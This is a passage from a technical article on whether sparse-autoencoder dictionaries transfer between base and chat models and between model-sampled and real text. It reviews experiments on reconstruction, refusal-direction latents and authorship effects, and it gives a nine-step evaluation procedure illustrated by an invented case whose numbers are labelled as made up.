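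Kissane and colleagues also ran a smaller test that did change the text. They had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions with greedy decoding, then measured both SAEs on the answers, again excluding the outliers.

| SAE | Loss increase, the Pile | Loss increase, rollouts | Explained variance, the Pile | Explained variance, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's own | 0.08 | 0.30 | 69.2% | 54.4% |
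| Base model's | 0.10 | 0.33 | 60.9% | 49.7% |

On Mistral, moving from the Pile to the rollouts lowered explained variance by 11 to 15 points, while using the base model's SAE instead of the chat model's lowered it by 5 to 8, so the text had the larger effect. On Qwen, the model had the larger effect, lowering explained variance by 10 to 17 points, compared with 2 to 10 for the text.

This tests transfer from real text to the model's own text, but a dictionary fitted on samples has to transfer in the opposite direction. The two sets of text also differ in kind as well as author, and greedy answers are unusually predictable. Mistral gave the tokens of its own answers a geometric mean probability of about 85%, which fell to about 63% with the chat SAE's reconstructions. On the Pile, it fell from 18% to 17%.

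### One model, two kinds of text

In November 2024, Kissane and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and varied the text. They fitted two SAEs to Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of conversations that also supplied prompts for Gemma Scope 2. They formatted both datasets with the model's chat template, so the template could not account for any difference between the SAEs.

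| SAE fitted on | Tested on | L0 | Loss increase | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 0.39 | 81.2% |
| The Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 0.50 | 75.4% |
| LMSYS | The Pile | 71 | 0.62 | 74.2% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 0.28 | 80.8% |

On each text, the SAE fitted on the other text explained 6 to 7 points less variance while using more latents. The Pile SAE increased the loss by an additional 0.11 nats on conversations, whereas the LMSYS SAE increased it by an additional 0.34 on the Pile. This is a reason for caution about fitting a dictionary on chat rollouts and using it on documents, although the evaluation used only 20 samples of 2,048 tokens from each source.

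We can learn little about individual features from a gap of six points. Kissane and colleagues looked at one that matters for safety, the refusal direction. This is the difference between a model's average activation at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. Earlier work had linked it to whether chat models refuse. For each SAE, Kissane and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activations differed between the two kinds of request, then looked for the combination of the top $k$ latents that came closest to the direction.

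It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the LMSYS SAE. The top LMSYS latent was active on the template tokens after harmful requests. One of the top Pile latents was often active at the end of the assistant's answers, and another on newlines, often in text about chemistry. Harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so these results fit the earlier argument that rare concepts tend not to get a latent.

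Two further SAEs were fitted on the base version of Qwen to test whether the model or the text mattered more. The base-model SAE fitted on LMSYS conversations captured the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE fitted on the chat model with the Pile, so the text mattered more than the model for this feature.

However, Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and fitted one SAE per condition. Without SAEs trained from other random seeds, we can't tell how often a Pile SAE would learn a good refusal latent by chance. The gap is large, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the ranking is based on four dictionaries and needs to be repeated on other features.

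The result also says little about model-sampled text. The responses in LMSYS come from many different models, so most of them are not Qwen's own. Another SAE, fitted only on the users' messages, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did, with just 100 million tokens. The benefit therefore did not require anyone's responses, let alone the model's own. (The refusal direction is measured before the response begins, so responses could still matter for other features.)

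### Splitting the gap on six models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, testing three layers in each model. They fitted SAEs with 65,536 latents to the base models on two billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus, and used LMSYS as the chat text.

Switching the text to conversations while keeping the base model left about 5% more of the variance unexplained. Also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The base SAEs left about 9% more unexplained than SAEs fitted directly on the chat models and conversations. That difference might have been larger with equal training, because the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

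These two steps correspond to the two brackets in the equation above. The value for the chat model on pretraining text, $F(C,w)$, is missing, so the 2–3% figure applies only to conversations. Kissane and colleagues did test this combination on Mistral, where the base SAE's explained variance was seven points lower on the chat model than on the base model. The SAEs were of different types, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference between them is a reason not to treat 2–3% as a constant.

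The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in either step. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included many conversations, which would make the base and chat versions more alike. This could explain why switching models had little effect. It is less clear why switching the text also had little effect, since the Qwen SAEs were trained on the same corpus as the others.

### Similar activations or the same latents in new roles

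Kissane and colleagues suggested that a base model's dictionary works on the chat model because the two models' activations are very similar. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested this idea with models fine-tuned on mathematics and on Python code.

| | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
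| Loss increase, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss increase, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of each latent's activations | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The SAE transferred only where the activations were similar, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* predicted. But these are just two cases, and Gemma v1 was already known to be unusual. About 10% of the sampled latents in Gemma v1 still had a correlation above 0.8, so some may have kept their meaning even though the reconstruction as a whole failed.

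Galichin and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call feature drift. On this view, chat training mostly keeps the base model's features but changes when and how strongly they activate. A dictionary fitted on the base model would then still have the right directions, even if the chat model combined them differently.

To test this, they ran both versions of each model on the same ten million tokens of SlimPajama and selected the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated the explained ratio,

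$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}}\big)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The intersection ratio, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 latents are active per token in each model, this means that the models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

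The results show that a base dictionary can describe activations that differ somewhat from the base model's. They don't rule out similarity as the main reason for transfer, because more than 80% of tokens passed the 0.9 threshold and probably dominate the average. The explained ratio test is also easy to pass, because the selection guarantees a large denominator. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance is $2 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$, so any reconstruction whose squared error is less than a fifth of the vector's squared length passes.

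On the other hand, a high cosine similarity can hide large differences. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 5 and a specific vector of length 1, at right angles to it. If the specific parts of two activations are also at right angles to each other, they have nothing in common, but the cosine similarity of the whole activations is

$$\frac{25}{26} \approx 0.96.$$

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, already a chat model, separately on four tasks and used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to compare its activations before and after. The cosine similarity of the activations never fell below 0.96, but the similarity of the latent activation vectors fell as low as 0.56, after 2,000 training examples on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The drop was largest in the latest of the three layers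 tested. This supports one part of the drift hypothesis, that fine-tuning changes which latents are active even when the activations look almost the same.

The two explanations are compatible. A dictionary can work on a new model if the new activations are still sums of the dictionary's directions. This is likely when the new activations are nearly identical to the old ones, but it can also be true when they have changed a lot. Neither test shows that the latents kept their meanings, which is the strongest of the three claims about transfer.

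Galichin and colleagues' study of refusal comes closest to testing what individual latents do. They used one dictionary for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and for each version selected the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The best combination of the latents selected on the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction, against 0.34 for those selected on the base model. Only five latents were in both sets. But the requests were in the chat template for the chat model and in plain text for the base model, so the format may account for some of the difference.

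### Format without a change of author

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much format alone can change which latents are active, using 27 published SAEs for eight base models. They took 1,000 short prompts and changed the text around a fixed phrase. They then compared the latents active on the phrase's last token before and after the change, using the same overlap measure as the intersection ratio.

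| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence in front | 0.38 |
| A distracting task to be ignored | 0.36 |
| An instruction to restate and answer the request | 0.39 |
| A structured wrapper, such as the label "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Additional punctuation | 0.69 |
| A replaced word, such as another person's name | 0.78 |

About half of the latents active on the token with the structured wrapper had been inactive without it, even though the model, the token and the phrase were unchanged. Part of the effect may come from weak latents, since one that goes from zero to barely active counts as much as one that becomes very active. But averaged over the SAEs, the largest consistent changes in latent activation were also about three times as large for added context and wrappers as for small edits to punctuation or words.

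When Mei and Ma blocked later tokens in Pythia-70M from attending to the inserted text, the latents' response to the unrelated sentence and the distracting task fell to less than a tenth of its original size. This suggests that the latents were responding more to the inserted text itself than to the shift in the token's position.

These numbers provide some of the baseline that the drift experiment lacks. Galichin and colleagues found an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5 between a base model and its chat version, and putting a single label in front of a prompt can reduce the overlap to 0.38 within one model. The comparison is rough because the SAEs and the selection of tokens differ, but it shows that a low overlap isn't, by itself, evidence of a lasting change in what latents do.

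A chat model's rollouts also differ from ordinary documents in context, not only in who wrote them. A rollout follows a prompt and sits inside a template, while a web page has neither, so different latents would be active even if the same person had written both. Comparing the two can isolate the effect of authorship only if the prompt and template are the same for both.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

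A language model computes its activations from the tokens it receives, so the same text produces the same activations whether a person or a model wrote it. Authorship can therefore matter only through differences in the text. Any model could detect some of these, such as differences in style or content. Others depend on which model processes the text, such as how closely each word matches that model's predictions.

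Differences in style clearly affect the latents. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish human from AI text using latents from the original Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, without adapting the SAEs. On four test sets, it ranked a random AI text above a random human one 94% to 97% of the time. The AI texts came from dozens of language models, so the classifier detected machine writing in general rather than Gemma's in particular.

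Such a classifier may succeed partly because of trivial features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined a latent that separated ChatGPT's text from human text with a score of 0.82 on the same scale, and found that it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points to more substantial habits, such as long-winded introductions and repetition, but reports that detection becomes difficult when the prompt asks for a different style. Such classifiers therefore largely detect the style that a default prompt produces, and more varied prompts could reduce the difference between model and human text.

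The best evidence on a model's response to its own text in particular comes from G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

which is low when the model is confident about the next token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 on web text without a template. This comparison changes the author, the kind of text and the format together.

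G. and Lindsey then had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and gave every model all the answers in the same format. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this held in both directions for every pair, it can't be due to one model writing more predictable text. The difference between means was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. The comparison with web text used medians instead of means, but the difference there was much larger.

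Base models showed no such difference. In OLMo-3 32B, which was released at several stages of training, the difference appeared after training on example conversations, at first only in the assistant's turn. Later training on preferences extended it to user turns and to text without a template. If entropy is a good guide, whether a base model wrote a text itself matters little beyond the text's content and style. The best evidence for an effect of authorship in *FaithfulSAE* is the comparison between two Pythia models. Both are base models, so that result would have no obvious cause other than chance.

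Because entropy describes a model's output and a dictionary describes its activations, G. and Lindsey also grouped the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model by entropy and by the surprise of the latest token. Surprise is the negative log of the probability the model gave that token. They averaged the activations in each group and compared the directions along which these averages varied.

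When the base and chat models both processed web text, their directions were mostly similar. When the chat model processed its own responses, its directions were nearly perpendicular to the base model's. To find out why, G. and Lindsey kept the chat model and format fixed and replaced the model's responses with those of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for the two sets of responses were nearly as far apart as in the original comparison, which had changed the text's author, the model and the format together.

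This result is striking but narrow, because it concerns only how the model represents entropy and surprise. Most of the features that people look for in a dictionary are about subjects, grammar or intentions. The replacement responses came from a much smaller model, so they probably differed in quality and style as well as in how surprising they were. The entropy directions may also play little part in the model's computation, since pushing activations along them hardly changed the model's output entropy. Pushing activations along the surprise directions did change it.

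If dictionaries reflect this difference, a dictionary fitted only on a chat model's own responses would learn directions for uncertainty that don't suit users' messages, retrieved documents or other programs' output. Greedy decoding could worsen the mismatch, because the corpus would then contain few tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

Results are mixed on whether models can identify their own text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found a direction in that chat model's activations that influences its judgements of authorship, while the corresponding base model could barely tell its own text from human writing. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, which tended to choose the answer they rated best. *Emergent Introspective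 Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other work in which some models performed clearly above chance.

G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could report when someone else had written the beginning of its response, but the information behind that report lay entirely outside the directions they had identified for entropy and surprise. A model could therefore have different activations on its own text and still fail to recognise it in this sense.

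None of these experiments compares dictionaries fitted on different authors' responses to the same prompts. Kissane and colleagues suggested a version of this in which the studied model would answer the LMSYS prompts itself, but left it for later because the refusal direction depends only on the prompts. Such a comparison would need to match the template, the number of tokens and the length of the responses, and repeat each fit with several seeds. It should also include responses from another model of similar ability. If those gave the same latents as the studied model's own responses, there would be little reason to generate new rollouts instead of using existing collections of conversations.

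## Testing a dictionary on real text, step by step

None of the experiments so far matched latents between dictionaries fitted on sampled text and dictionaries fitted on real text, so a researcher who wants to rely on sampled text has to run the test. The nine steps below check reconstruction first, then whether the latents are the same, and then whether they keep their meanings. Most steps compare the dictionary with others fitted on real text. Someone with too little real text to fit a dictionary can still run steps 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but won't know what score to expect.

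All nine steps use the same example, the "invented case", and all of its numbers are made up. A researcher has generated a corpus from a base model whose training data is not public, and wants a dictionary for studying the model's activations on web pages, code and scientific papers.

### 1. Choose the real text and clean it

A dictionary can transfer to news articles but fail on code, so the researcher has to define "real text" as a particular corpus. They list the kinds of document that matter, collect some of each, and set a test portion aside before fitting anything. Splitting the corpus by website or code repository is better than splitting it by passage, since pages from one site often share whole paragraphs.

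Memorised passages can make transfer look easier than it is. To find them, the researcher can search the sampled corpus for exact matches, and can also give the model the first 50 tokens of a test passage and check whether its most probable continuation matches the next 50. But many of them are licences, laws and famous quotations, which also turn up in ordinary use, so I would keep all the memorised passages as a separate group and report the results with and without it.

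Recent web pages also contain text that language models wrote. It still counts as real text here, but it probably shares some stylistic habits with the sampled corpus. Detectors won't find all of it. A simpler check is to test the dictionary separately on pages published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If it does clearly worse on those pages, model-written text may be inflating the overall result, although topics and file formats have also changed since then.

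### 2. Fit matched dictionaries

The researcher fits at least two dictionaries on sampled text and two on real text, all with the same width, L0, number of tokens and context length. Three of each are better, because step 6 needs a third real-text dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to fit each of their dictionaries on 500 million tokens. At that rate, six dictionaries would take three days.

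A TopK encoder fixes L0 directly. With a sparsity penalty, the same $\lambda$ can give a different L0 on each corpus, so the researcher has to adjust $\lambda$ until the L0 values match. Context can also differ, because unconditional samples start at the beginning of a document, while blocks cut from real documents often start in the middle. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researcher should take the beginnings of real documents as well. The difference should stay if the goal is only to find out whether the dictionary works in practice.

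Each dictionary needs its own random seed and its own sample of documents. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their random starting values. Suppose that two dictionaries start from the same weights and that each direction ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. If the two directions moved away from that point in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is still

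$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64,$$

which is close to the usual matching threshold of 0.7, although the dictionaries have learned nothing in common.

The researcher should also decide in advance what would count as a failure, because with nine steps and thousands of latents, it is easy to find a favourable number afterwards.

### 3. Fill in the cross-evaluation table

Testing both kinds of dictionary on both kinds of text gives four combinations. In the invented example, every dictionary has 16,384 latents and a TopK encoder that keeps 64 of them active. Each score is an average over three seeds.

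| Fitted on | Tested on | FVU | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Sampled text | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Real text | Sampled text | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sampled text | Real text | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Real text | Real text | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The last two rows matter most, because they use the same test text. Changing the dictionary's training text costs 0.03 in both columns.

A few outlier tokens can dominate these averages, as they did for Mistral 7B, so the researcher should report results with and without activations of unusual size. For a chat model, the researcher should also report the template's special tokens in a separate row.

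The average can also hide a failure on one kind of document. In the invented case, the dictionaries fitted on sampled text have an FVU of 0.23 on web pages, compared with 0.22 for those fitted on real text. On the reference lists of scientific papers, the values are 0.41 and 0.23. The researcher had cut the samples off at 1,024 tokens, so few were long enough to include a reference list.

Good scores here support only the claim that reconstruction transfers. The best evidence for this limit comes from artificial data with known features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, some of which tend to occur together and some of which are subtypes of others. They fitted five types of SAE with 4,096 latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the true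 features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct activations with only the first part of the dictionary, matched the features best despite poor reconstruction.

### 4. Match the latents and compare with the seed baseline

The researcher matches latents across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, as described earlier. In the invented example, two dictionaries fitted on the same kind of text share 55% of their latents, while a sampled-text dictionary and a real-text dictionary share 45%. The change of text therefore lowers the overlap by ten percentage points, or about 1,600 latents. Most of the other mismatches would occur even if both dictionaries were fitted on the same kind of text.

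A ten-point gap between two pairs of dictionaries could be luck. With three dictionaries per corpus, there are three pairs within each corpus and nine pairs across. In the invented case, agreement ranges from 54% to 56% for pairs within a corpus and from 44% to 46% for pairs across, so the gap is much larger than the spread. The researcher should calculate the within-corpus baseline for both corpora, because if the sampled-text dictionaries agreed with each other only 45% of the time, the result across corpora might reflect their instability rather than different features.

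A threshold of 0.7 is high enough to rule out chance matches. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, and the best of 16,384 random candidates reaches only about 0.09. Partial matches are a bigger problem, because if a histogram shows many pairs between 0.5 and 0.8, the percentage of matches depends heavily on the chosen threshold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, which makes the exact threshold less important.

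*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses fractions to measure how well two latents match, whereas a threshold would count them as either a full match or no match. In one example, two latents from different seeds both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's activation energy corresponded to the second latent, but only 55% of the second's corresponded to the first.

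Neither method shows that matched latents have the same meaning on both corpora, which is the subject of step 8.

### 5. Compare firing rates

A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. The researcher measures this for every latent in the sampled-text dictionaries, first on held-out sampled text and then on real text. These rates vary widely. *ContextBench* (2025) selected 205 latents from public dictionaries after discarding any that were active on more than 2% of tokens or on less than 0.001%, which is about ten tokens per million.

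Suppose that a latent in the invented case has this rate on sampled text but never fires in a sample of one million tokens of real text. If the true rate were the same on both and the tokens were independent, the number of firings would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and the probability of none would be

$$e^{-10} \approx 0.00005.$$

By the $3/N$ rule mentioned earlier, the researcher can also be 95% confident that the latent's rate on real text is below three per million tokens. (At a rate $r$, the chance of no firings in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-rN}$, which falls to 5% when $rN \approx 3$.)

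Both calculations overstate the evidence, because tokens are not independent. A latent for chess notation might fire fifty times in one document and not at all in the next thousand. If the ten expected firings would come from two documents, the chance of seeing none is closer to $e^{-2}$, or 14%. Counting documents is safer. In the invented case, the latent fired in 80 of 10,000 sampled documents of 1,000 tokens each. It should then fire in about eight of a thousand real documents of the same length, and the chance that it fires in none is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. The corresponding upper limit is three documents per thousand.

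The expected count is an estimate. If the researcher had measured the rate on only a million sampled tokens and seen ten firings, the comparison would be ten against zero in two samples of equal size. If the true rates were equal, the chance that all ten firings fall in the first sample would be $1/2^{10}$, about 0.001, or roughly twenty times the Poisson figure. Measuring firing rates requires no training, so there is little reason to use short samples.

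If each of the 16,384 latents had an expected count of eight documents, five or six would still be absent from the real sample by chance. In the invented case, 120 latents with an expected count of at least eight never fire on real text, so chance explains few of them. Most respond to sentences repeated in loops or to garbled word endings. The 120 make up less than 1% of the dictionary, and the waste does little harm. A latent for a legitimate subject can also fail to fire because the real sample doesn't cover that subject, so the researcher has to check what each of these latents responds to.

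Changes in frequently active latents are harder to interpret. Some of the dense latents Sun and colleagues identified track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. The firing rates of these latents can change when paragraphs get shorter, even if the latents describe the model equally well. Counting only activations above, say, a tenth of a latent's usual strength excludes many of the weak activations that a TopK encoder produces on tokens it fits badly.

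Similar firing rates on both corpora show that the latents remain in use. They could still respond to different things.

### 6. List the missing latents

Step 5 finds latents that aren't needed for real text. It is a more serious failure if the sampled-text dictionary has no latent for a feature of real text. To find candidates for such features, the researcher takes latents that appear in two real-text dictionaries and checks which have no counterpart in a sampled-text dictionary. Repeating the check on a third real-text dictionary shows how many would be missing even from a dictionary fitted on real text.

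In the invented case, about 9,000 latents appear in the first two real-text dictionaries.

| Firing rate on real text | Latents | Missing from the third real-text dictionary | Missing from a sampled-text dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 4,000 | 20% | 32% |
| Below 0.01% | 2,000 | 35% | 70% |

The sampled-text dictionary lacks about 3,040 of these latents, and the third real-text dictionary lacks 1,800. The change of text therefore accounts for about 1,240 of the missing latents. More than half of those are in the rarest group, and common features have mostly transferred.

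Grouping by firing rate is necessary because unmatched latents tend to fire rarely, whatever the reason they have no match. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new type of SAE with a standard one. The new type's apparently novel latents had median firing rates of 0.8% to 1.0%, against at least 2.5% for the shared ones, and a control matched by firing rate accounted for a substantial part of the apparent novelty. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) offers a more precise method than broad groups, pairing each latent with one from the comparison group whose firing-rate percentile is within a set distance. A limit of five percentile points removed almost all of the difference in firing rate between its two groups but kept only 55% of the pairs. Looser limits kept more pairs but left more of the difference.

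Next, the researcher ranks the missing latents by firing rate and inspects the most frequent first. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were the least likely to reappear with another seed, but that many unmatched latents fired often, so rarity does not explain every absence. For each important missing latent, the researcher can compare the two dictionaries' reconstruction errors on the tokens where it is active. If the errors are similar, the sampled-text dictionary probably represents the same information with several other latents, but if its error is much larger, information is missing too. In the invented case, latents for author names and page ranges in reference lists rank near the top, and the sampled-text dictionary's error is much larger on their tokens.

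The list can be short even when many features are missing, because it can't include a feature that the dictionaries learned from neither corpus. Artificial data can help estimate how many features the list misses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's software lets users change how often each feature occurs, and fitting an SAE on their standard benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU. A researcher could make 500 features ten times rarer in one version of the data, run steps 2 to 6, and count how many of the 500 appear on the list. The standard settings would make this test too easy, since even the rarest features have a base probability of 1 in 2,000.

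### 7. Probe for known concepts

The previous steps treat every latent alike, but a user usually cares about particular concepts. The researcher lists these concepts before looking at the dictionary, collects labelled examples from real text, and trains sparse probes, each limited to one or a few latents. For comparison, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real-text dictionaries and an ordinary logistic regression on the model's full activations.

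Comparing the three results helps locate the problem. If all three are good, the concept has transferred. If only the sampled-text dictionary does badly, it probably lacks a suitable latent. If the logistic regression also does badly, the labels may be poor or the model may not represent the concept at that layer.

How the researcher chooses the latents also matters. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, they found latents with an accuracy of about 80%. Only some of these also worked on other kinds of question. At one layer, the latents that worked well on yes-or-no questions, equations and questions about celebrities were different from those found using SQuAD. Combining several latents improved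 accuracy on SQuAD, but did no better than the best single latent on the other kinds of question.

A latent chosen on sampled text may therefore fail on real text even though the dictionary contains a better one. To check for this, the researcher should repeat the selection on labelled real text and test the new choice on a separate portion. Logistic regressions on the full activations are an imperfect standard for comparison, since Heindrich and colleagues' also varied widely on new data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that such regressions usually generalised better than SAE probes on eight altered test sets, including some in other languages.

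Accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts. If a concept occurs once per 100,000 tokens and a latent fires wrongly on 0.1% of other tokens, there are about a hundred false detections for every real occurrence. These errors would barely show in a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The F1 score is more informative because it combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of cases detected). In *SynthSAEBench*, logistic regressions reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE peaked at about 0.88. So a single latent can't realistically be expected to score 1, even with ideal artificial features.

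Small differences between dictionaries may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated standard tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. For probes with one latent, two scores had to differ by 3.5 percentage points before the difference was reliable. In a version with 113 datasets instead of five, the threshold fell to 0.4 points. Neither threshold includes variation between dictionaries fitted from different seeds, which is another reason to test several dictionaries.

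In the invented case, the researcher tests 20 concepts, and the two kinds of dictionary give similar results for all except configuration files and reference lists. For reference lists, the best latent has an F1 of 0.35 in the sampled-text dictionaries and 0.80 in the real-text ones, while logistic regression reaches 0.93. So the model represents reference lists, but the sampled-text dictionaries have no good latent for them.

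### 8. Score the explanations again on real text

To test whether latents keep their meanings, the researcher has a language model explain each latent from sampled text. A second language model uses the unchanged explanation to predict which passages of real text activate the latent, and the researcher compares its accuracy with its accuracy on held-out sampled text. The test passages should include weak activations as well as the strongest ones, and some inactive passages that resemble the active ones, because otherwise a vague explanation can score well.

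The main reason to use both corpora is that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the text, as it did for the BERT neuron described earlier. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in the model's activations. Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions and 20 of 25 real neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. A convincing pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues partly explain the patterns in random directions by showing that each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, where nearby sentences have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will then have something in common, but what they share depends on the corpus.

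They also measured whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction. It did for about 27% of neuron–word pairs in novels and 23% in Wikipedia passages. Only about 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both.

A high score on real text can also mislead because an SAE fitted to an untrained model can score nearly as well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model explain them and score the explanations. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. When they replaced each token's embedding with fresh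 noise, so that the same token no longer had a consistent input, the scores fell to near chance.

Many latents in the random models responded to only one word or a few, such as "tasks" or "papers". These latents are easy to explain, and the explanations should hold on any corpus that contains the words. A dictionary of such latents could therefore pass step 8 without capturing much of what the model learned. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how widely each latent's activation is spread across different tokens. They calculate each token's share of the latent's total activation, then use these shares as the probabilities in the entropy formula given earlier. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while latents in the random models remained tied to fewer tokens. Entropy is an indirect measure of abstraction, since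 noise also spreads activation over many tokens. The researcher can still report explanation scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy latents, and fit one more dictionary to a randomised copy of the model as a control.

Latents that never fire on real text can't be scored on it. Leaving them out raises the average, so the researcher should report how many there are. In Chanin's experiment, a difference between average explanation scores for the same SAE had to be at least 1.6 percentage points to be reliable, so a one-point drop isn't reliable evidence of a change. In the invented case, the average falls from 80% to 77%. Most latents' scores hardly change, but 6% lose more than 20 points. One of these latents is explained as "apologies", which fits the sampled text, but on real web pages it responds mainly to legal disclaimers.

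### 9. Intervene on the latents

An explanation describes when a latent is active. It doesn't show whether the latent's direction affects what the model does. To test this, the researcher removes the contribution of latent $i$ from the activation,

$$x' = x - z_i\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and lets the model continue from $x'$. This leaves the rest of the activation intact, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The researcher records which next tokens become more or less likely, then compares the effects on sampled text, on real text, and when removing the matching latent from a real-text dictionary. Subtracting a random direction of the same length provides a control.

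Removing a latent's normal contribution is more informative than multiplying it by ten, because very large changes can disrupt the model whatever the direction represents. An effect that matches the explanation shows that the direction influences the output as expected on that text. It doesn't show that the latent is a single unit in the model's computation, since removing a direction also changes every feature that partly overlaps with it.

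Standard tests of this kind have weaknesses. In RAVEL, the researcher copies selected latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs scored 0.72–0.74 at moderate and high L0. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values scored 0.57–0.62, but those whose directions could move slightly from their random starting values did about as well as the fully trained ones.

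The last result is less damaging than it sounds, because "slightly" meant keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the random starting direction. This lets a latent turn a good part of the way towards a real feature. It can reach a similarity of 0.6 even to a feature at right angles to its starting direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did do worse. But random directions still got a RAVEL score of 0.6, so a researcher can't judge a dictionary by that score alone.

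Chanin found more serious problems with two other tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, so they are poor choices for a transfer test. Both remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. In some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained, so an almost untrained SAE could score higher than a fully trained one.

In the invented case, the researcher removes 200 latents one at a time. For 180 of them, the removal affects the same next tokens on both corpora. Most of the other 20 also had explanations that failed in step 8.

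### The verdict in the invented case

The researcher can use the sampled-text dictionaries to reconstruct and explore activations on web pages. These dictionaries reconstruct activations almost as well as ones fitted on real text, few common latents are missing, and most explanations still apply. But the researcher should not claim that the two corpora give the same dictionary, because seed differences don't explain why about 1,240 latents are missing.

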